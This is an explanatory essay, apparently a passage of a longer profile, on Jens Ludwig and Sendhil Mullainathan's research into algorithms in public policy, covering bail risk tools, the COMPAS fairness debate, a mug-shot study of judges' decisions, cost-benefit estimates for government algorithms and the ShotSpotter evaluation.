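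That September, Ludwig and Mullainathan developed the point in a paper on criminal justice, *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021). They call the record so far disappointing. Many tools were no more accurate than judges or had no effect on what courts did, and some were harmful. They blame "shoddy construction" more than anything inherent in machine learning.

Ludwig and Mullainathan's first example is a tool that predicts only part of what matters. A judge passing sentence considers remorse, personal culpability and what the crime deserves, so a score for the risk of rearrest can lead the judge to give that risk too much weight. Pretrial release suits prediction better because the judge is supposed to consider little besides risk. Builders also ignore the selective labels problem and evaluate their tools only on people whom past judges released. They give little thought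 to the judge who will read the score. Ludwig and Mullainathan admit that researchers have not yet worked out how to tell judges when to overrule a tool.

They argue that bad tools stay in use because the agencies that buy them can't judge their quality and no regulator requires a proper test. For example, agencies often decide who gets a place in a social program by predicting who will commit crimes, but they need to know whom the program would help, which is a causal question. In 2015, Ludwig warned about the reverse mistake of treating a prediction question as a causal one.

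This account of why tools fail is persuasive, but it makes the general case for algorithms hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on poor construction. A city council deciding whether to buy a tool also has to consider what the market is likely to sell it, and Ludwig and Mullainathan's own evidence suggests that the tools on sale are often poor.

Ludwig concedes more to the objection about secrecy than to any other. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge relied on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he couldn't examine the formula, but the state's supreme court rejected the argument. Ludwig told Chicago Booth that governments shouldn't buy algorithms "the same way we procure phones for the police department". He said it is "not an acceptable answer" for a company to say that it can't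 explain its algorithm because the method is its intellectual property.

He suggested that governments rely more on algorithms built in-house or by nonprofits. His own lab builds such algorithms, including the New York release tool, which it developed with a company called Luminosity. The tool uses eight factors, and the public can try it on a website that also reports its performance. This is more openness than the 2019 paper called for. The paper's minimum requirement was that companies store their records so that the parties to a lawsuit could obtain them, which would not help a defendant who had to challenge a score the day after an arrest.

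### COMPAS and the fairness proof

COMPAS became the best-known example of algorithmic bias in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica studied its scores in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and mislabeled white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. After the journalists accounted for criminal history, later offenses, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher risk score for future crime of any kind. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed the analysis but wouldn't share its calculations, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

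One of Ludwig and Mullainathan's two replies is that COMPAS isn't really machine learning, because its formula seems to come largely from human judgment. That is a fair point about the label, but it doesn't refute the finding. Researchers at the Center for Court Innovation, a nonprofit, tested a simple nine-question formula on more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City and found a similar pattern. Among people who were not rearrested, the formula rated almost a quarter of Black defendants as high risk, compared with 10 percent of white defendants, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study Finds Algorithms Used Appropriately Can Reduce Racial Disparities*.

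The other reply is mathematical. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, with Manish Raghavan, proved in 2016 that common standards of fairness conflict, and Alexandra Chouldechova published a related proof in 2017. A tool is calibrated if a given score means the same risk in every group. Unless its predictions are perfect, a calibrated tool can't also have the same rate of false positives and the same rate of false negatives in two groups that reoffend at different rates. In this invented example, a high rating means a 60 percent chance of reoffending in both groups, and a low rating means 20 percent.

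| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 400 | 300 |
| Rated high risk | 500 (300 reoffend) | 250 (150 reoffend) |
| Rated low risk | 500 (100 reoffend) | 750 (150 reoffend) |
| Rated high risk among those who don't reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Rated low risk among those who do reoffend | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The ratings are equally reliable for both groups, yet a law-abiding member of Group A is more than twice as likely to get a high one. The general relationship follows from the definitions. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk. The share of law-abiding people rated high risk is then

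*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* is the same in both groups and *p* is not, the two error rates can't both match.

The proof applies to judges as much as to software, so unequal error rates alone don't show that a tool is worse than the person it advises, though they do show which group its mistakes affect more. If *p* comes from arrest records, some of the difference between the groups may also reflect where the police were looking. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that algorithms have "equity knobs", which let officials adjust a tool to their own idea of fairness. The proof means that making a tool fairer by one measure can make it less fair by another, so someone with the authority to choose between them has to do it.

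### Ben Green and what happens in use

Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks people in this debate focus too much on the algorithm. In his 2026 book *Algorithmic Realism*, he argues that people should judge an algorithm by what it does in the world, since a tool can meet every technical standard for accuracy and fairness and still fail. Green told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, that as a young data scientist he worked on a model to help Memphis decide which run-down properties to repair or demolish. The web platform stopped working soon after his team handed it over, and the city didn't have the money to act on the predictions anyway.

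Judges can produce unequal results even when a risk score is unbiased. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* summarizes an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants, some of which included an estimate of the chance of reoffending. Adding the estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5 to 44.4 percent for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8 to 61.2 percent for relatively poor ones.

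A milder version of this happened with the New York tool that Ludwig's lab helped build. The city's previous tool recommended release for 41 percent of white defendants and 32 percent of Black defendants. The new one, introduced in November 2019, recommended it for 83.5 percent of white defendants and 83.9 percent of Black defendants. Judges then released white defendants at a rate 3 percentage points higher than Black defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan report this themselves and treat it as evidence that the humans matter more than the technology. By Green's standard, an evaluation of the tool should include this gap, because defendants experience the judge's decision, not the recommendation. Ludwig and Mullainathan partly agree, since they also say that builders must plan for how judges will respond.

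Ludwig and Green differ more over what else a government might do. In an earlier talk, according to notes on Joho the Blog, Green argued that making individual decisions fairer can distract from larger reforms. He mentioned that 71 percent of New York voters supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, a change that would need no risk score for those cases. Ludwig does not appear to have answered this argument or replied to Green's book. He usually takes the decision as given and compares how well judges and algorithms predict. Such comparisons leave out alternatives like Kentucky's automatic release of people arrested for low-level offenses.

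## From mug shots to government programs, 2023 to 2026

In the bail research, judges and the algorithm did the same job, and Ludwig argued publicly that the algorithm did it better. His later work uses algorithms for tasks that people do badly or can't do at all, such as finding new ideas for scientists to test.

### How an algorithm can suggest a hypothesis

Social scientists have strict rules for testing hypotheses but almost none for coming up with them. Chicago Booth's *What's the Next Big Question in the Social Sciences?*, a magazine article about Ludwig and Mullainathan's research, explains to general readers how machine learning might help generate hypotheses. For example, an algorithm might use high-school students' essays to predict who will drop out. If it predicts well, something in the writing must be connected with dropping out, and researchers may want to study that connection.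 But they can't identify it by looking inside the model, which may contain millions of numbers with no obvious meaning.

Ludwig and Mullainathan's solution is a second algorithm that makes pairs of artificial examples, with the two in each pair as similar as possible except in whatever changes the first algorithm's prediction. People look at the pairs and describe the difference, which is much easier than finding a pattern in thousands of essays. In a passage the magazine quotes, the researchers say they want to "marry people's unique knowledge of what is comprehensible" with an algorithm's ability to find correlations.

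The dropout algorithm is only an illustration. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried the method on bail judges, using photographs of defendants.

### What the mug shots revealed

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan studied arrests made between January 2017 and January 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. They combined mug shots that the sheriff's office posts online with court and prison records, which gave them 51,751 usable cases. Judges jailed about 23 percent of the defendants in the main sample.

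The researchers first trained a neural network to predict whether the judge would jail the person from the mug shot alone. They trained a separate model on the charge, prior record, age and gender. The face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions, depending on the measure.

"Up to half" refers only to the predictable part of judges' decisions, and those decisions are hard to predict from any of this information, so it does not mean that a defendant's face decides half of all cases. Given one defendant whom a judge jailed and one whom a judge released, the model that uses only faces gives the jailed defendant the higher score about 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

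The researchers checked whether the algorithm had simply rediscovered racial bias or a preference for attractive people. Its predictions remained almost as useful after they controlled for age, gender, race, skin color and four traits that psychologists had already linked to how people react to faces, such as trustworthiness. The researchers also paid people to guess which of two defendants the judge had jailed. These guesses were modestly better than chance, but they didn't explain the algorithm's success either. The algorithm had apparently detected something that neither psychologists nor ordinary observers had noticed.

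Comparing real photographs would not have revealed which facial feature affected judges. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose a face consisted of 100 yes-or-no features and only one of them affected judges. A jailed defendant and a released one would differ in about 50 features, so an observer would have about 49 wrong explanations to consider. The second algorithm avoids this problem by starting with an artificial face and altering it to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail as much as possible, while changing little else.

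To avoid projecting their own ideas onto the altered faces, as people do with inkblots, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 54 other people to interpret them. Each participant looked at 50 pairs, guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail, and learned whether they were right. Their guesses were only slightly better than chance at first, but with practice they were right about two-thirds of the time. Nearly 40 percent of them said the faces differed in how well groomed the person looked. The researchers then made new pairs in which grooming stayed the same, and participants noticed that some faces were wider, rounder or puffier, which the paper calls "heavy-faced".

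Other people then rated real mug shots for these two features, so that the researchers could compare the ratings with what judges had done.

| Groups compared | Difference in share jailed |
|---|---|
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 percentage points |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7 percentage points |
| Violent and nonviolent charges | 4.8 percentage points |
| Quarters the algorithm rated most and least likely to be jailed | 20.4 percentage points |

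Judges were more likely to release well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan emphasize that both differences are larger than the one between defendants with violent and nonviolent charges. This comparison slightly favors the facial features, because the figures for those features compare the two extremes and leave out the middle half of defendants, while the figures for charges include everyone.

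The results are well protected against a common problem, in which researchers try many models and end up with one that fits their data by luck. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases and didn't touch them until the journal had accepted the paper. When they repeated the analysis on these cases, the main findings were similar.

### Why the study can't identify dangerous people

Ludwig and Mullainathan trained the algorithm on judges' decisions, so it predicts whom a judge will jail, not who will commit a crime. A court that followed its predictions would only be copying judges' reactions to people's appearance. They explicitly reject the idea that it spots criminals by their faces, which they associate with the "long-discredited field of phrenology".

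The study gives some support to Ludwig's earlier claim that vivid but irrelevant information distracts judges. It tentatively concludes that the face predicts detention because judges make mistakes, and grooming is a plausible example of such a distraction. But a feature that people can name may not be what influences the judge. Someone arrested after a fight may look disheveled in the photograph, and the judge may be reacting to the police account of the fight, which the algorithm didn't have.

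Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing a cause is beyond the scope of the paper, but they provide some evidence. The two features don't appear to be simply proxies for substance abuse, mental health or social class. In an experiment, people imagined they were judges and saw criminal records with randomly altered mug shots. They were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well groomed or less heavy-faced. Because the alterations were random, the faces must have caused this difference. The participants weren't real judges, though, and their decisions were hypothetical.

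The method succeeded on its own terms by producing two ideas that were new even to staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. But it can't produce an entirely new concept, such as gravity or probability, because people have to be able to name what they see. The authors suggest using it to find out what in an X-ray leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis, or what in a job interview increases racial disparities. Those would be useful discoveries, but we can't know from one study of mug shots how often the method will work elsewhere.

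### What an infinite return means

Ludwig also extended his argument from courts to government in general. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, ask whether economists are paying too much attention to algorithms and conclude that, at least in public policy, they are paying too little. Their measure is the marginal value of public funds, or MVPF, which is the benefit a policy gives people divided by its net cost to government:

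MVPF = Δ*W* / (Δ*E* − Δ*C*)

Δ*W* is the benefit, Δ*E* is what the government spends up front, and Δ*C* is what it saves as a result. If a policy has benefits and its savings exceed its cost, economists call the MVPF infinite.

An infinite MVPF is less dramatic than it sounds. A program that cost $4 million, saved $4,000,001 and slightly helped one person would also have one. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that the infinity comes from how the formula works, and that other measures would give large but finite numbers.

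Their most detailed example is the New York release tool that Ludwig's lab helped build. They start from the bail simulation, which reduced the number of people jailed by about 40 percent. They assume that New York would get only a quarter of this reduction, or 10 percent, because judges don't always follow a tool. With 20,000 cases a year and half of the defendants jailed, that means 1,000 fewer people jailed each year.

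The average stay in the city's Rikers Island jail is 115 days, at an average cost of about $1,500 a day. A jail still needs most of its staff when one person leaves, so the authors count only a fifth of the average cost as savings. Each avoided stay then saves

115 × $1,500 × 0.2 = $34,500

and 1,000 avoided stays save $34.5 million a year. The authors estimate that each defendant who avoids jail gains $3,200 in freedom and later earnings, for a total of $3.2 million. News reports put the cost of the tool at $2.7 million, which the authors raise to $4 million to allow for staff time that the reports may have missed. They also assume that the city has to rebuild the tool every year, although New York was still using the 2019 version in early 2024.

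The city would therefore spend $4 million to save $34.5 million. The estimates could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. At $34,500 per stay, the tool pays for itself if it keeps 116 people a year out of jail. That estimate of the savings per stay may be too high, because the staff at Rikers has hardly shrunk while the jail population has fallen sharply. But if the savings were only a fifth as large, the city would still save $6.9 million.

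The weaker assumption is that the tool leads judges to release more people. A formal evaluation was still in progress when the paper came out. New York was replacing an older tool, and Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that Kentucky's judges didn't seem to respond when their state did the same in 2013. If New York's judges didn't respond either, the city spent $4 million and saved nothing, and the MVPF was zero. New York's new tool recommends release for far more defendants than the old one did, so it probably had some effect, but the paper doesn't measure it.

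### Three other fields and a caution

Ludwig and colleagues also find an infinite MVPF in workplace safety, medicine and education. The quality of the evidence varies a lot.

| Decision | Estimated gain to government | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to release before trial | $34.5 million a year | Simulation and early figures from New York |
| Which workplaces to inspect | $209.3 million in extra taxes | Simulation |
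| Which patients to test for a heart attack | $4.8 billion a year | Simulation |
| Which students to place in remedial classes | $230 per student | Randomized trial |

Federal safety inspectors choose workplaces by counting recent injuries. The authors estimate that using an algorithm to predict future injuries instead would prevent at least 15,934 serious ones. Workers would avoid losing $844 million in income, and the government would collect about a quarter of it in taxes.

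The medical savings are the largest, but they don't all come from the algorithm. The calculation combines a better ranking of patients with a stricter rule about how much a patient must stand to gain to justify the price of a test. A hospital could adopt a stricter rule without an algorithm. The estimate also doesn't account for whether doctors would follow the recommendations.

The education case has the smallest savings but the best evidence, because researchers measured what happened when colleges used the algorithm. Colleges often use a test to decide which new students need remedial classes. In a randomized trial at seven colleges, an algorithm that used more of each student's academic background increased placement in college-level English by 13.6 percentage points, and pass rates didn't fall. It cost $140 per student, while the government saved $230 and the student saved $150.

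The authors chose all four examples themselves. They say it wasn't hard to find algorithms with infinite MVPFs, but that it would be premature to claim that algorithms do better than other policies on average. About 15 percent of the 130 policies in a public library of MVPF estimates also have infinite values. In a footnote, the authors add that they consider only algorithms carefully built and properly aligned with what policymakers want, since bad ones can be disastrous.

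Green (2026), in *Algorithmic Realism*, gives an example of what the MVPF figures therefore leave out: algorithms that wrongly remove people from government benefits.

Ludwig and colleagues use a high MVPF to help decide what researchers should test next, but they don't tell governments to expand these programs. They treat a high MVPF like an encouraging pilot study, such as the small class-size experiment in Indiana that led to a large randomized trial in Tennessee. They write that there is "only one way to find out" whether algorithms in general will fulfill their promise.

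They also explain why successful algorithms could spread more easily than other programs. A social program often gets worse as it grows, because the original staff were unusually skilled and devoted. Software runs the same way each time at little extra cost. But its predictions may not work well in a new place, and a small suburb could never recover $4 million from its own jail budget. The authors suggest that many suburbs might share one tool if its predictions worked well in all of them.

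### The Bike Shop

Ludwig now leads a lab devoted to this approach, the Bike Shop @UChicago. The University of Chicago announced it in *$20 million gift launches lab at Harris School*, and the Harris School of Public Policy dates the lab to February 4, 2026. The gift came from Thomas Dunn, a university trustee, and Susan Knapp Dunn. Mullainathan leads a sister lab at MIT.

The Bike Shop's name comes from Steve Jobs, who called computers "bicycles for the mind". A bicycle takes its rider farther than walking would but still needs a rider. According to the university, people usually imagine AI doing what humans can already do, while the Bike Shop will design algorithms "that can do things people cannot". The mug-shot study fits this description well, but the bail algorithm fits it less well because judges already make the same prediction.

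The university calls the lab's field algorithmic public policy. It covers tools that improve human decisions and tools that make proven programs cheaper to spread. The announcement lists four initial projects:

- Oeindrila Dube, a Harris School professor, is combining AI with behavioral science to help police officers make better decisions during their shifts.
- Mullainathan wants to use AI to give teachers a map of what their students find confusing.
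- Christopher Berry, who directs the university's institute for urban innovation, is working on fairer and more efficient ways for US cities to collect revenue.
- Amir Jina, Michael Kremer and Pedram Hassanzadeh want to bring AI weather forecasts to farmers in developing countries.

The weather project is close to the umbrella example from 2015, but the police project is much further from it, because an officer's decision changes what the other person does next.

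The announcement presents these projects as "what if" questions and gives no results, but says the lab will deploy interventions that "deliver proven impact at scale". A Milken Institute speaker biography describes the lab as "designed to deploy algorithms to improve social conditions at scale". This language is more confident than the 2024 paper, which calls for careful testing before expansion. The announcement quotes the university's president, the Harris School's dean and Thomas Dunn, but not Ludwig, so its promises are better attributed to the university than to him.

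### ShotSpotter and the 87-year wait

In November 2026 Ludwig and five coauthors released a paper on ShotSpotter, which Chicago had already stopped using. The system uses microphones to detect gunfire rather than forecasting crime, and it sends police to the location even when nobody calls 911. Chicago officers give first aid, so a faster response might save someone who is bleeding to death.

Ludwig's lab had made this argument before the city's contract ended on September 22, 2024. University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024), an op-ed in the *Chicago Tribune*, pointed out that the debate had been about whether ShotSpotter helps solve crimes and offered new data on how many shooting victims die. An editorial in the *Star Tribune* quoted the calculation behind an estimate of 85 lives saved a year, which multiplied a 4-percentage-point change in the death rate by 2,124 shootings.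 The editorial acknowledged that the original wording was hedged but called the result "determinative evidence" that the system saves many lives.

The later estimate is lower and much less certain. *Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing* (Chau, Cook and colleagues, 2026) compared shootings on either side of the borders between Chicago police districts with and without ShotSpotter. The study covered more than 41,000 victims and found that those on the ShotSpotter side were less likely to die, according to *Study*, Hecke's 2026 report for the news site CWB Chicago. The difference would amount to about 49 lives saved a year, but it could be due to chance. Determining whether it is, by the usual statistical standard, would take about 87 years of Chicago's shooting data.

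Chau and colleagues argue that the city can still make a sensible decision without waiting. The ShotSpotter contract cost about $9 million a year, and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so the system would be worth its price if it prevented one death a year. They estimate the probability that the benefits exceeded the costs at 70 to 99.6 percent. The higher figure assumes that ShotSpotter didn't cause more shootings.

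Chicago voters overwhelmingly supported a return to gunshot detection in a November 2026 referendum. CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology* reported that Mayor Brandon Johnson was preparing to test a possible replacement.

This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Ludwig's remark in 2025 that the United States has no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration to demand a randomized trial of each new policy. Such an agency would probably have rejected ShotSpotter on this evidence. Chau and colleagues reasonably reply that failing to prove a benefit doesn't prove there was none, and that people may die while a city waits for proof. But the seller of almost any cheap tool could make the same argument. The 70 percent figure is safer for a city to use because it doesn't rule out in advance that the technology made things worse.
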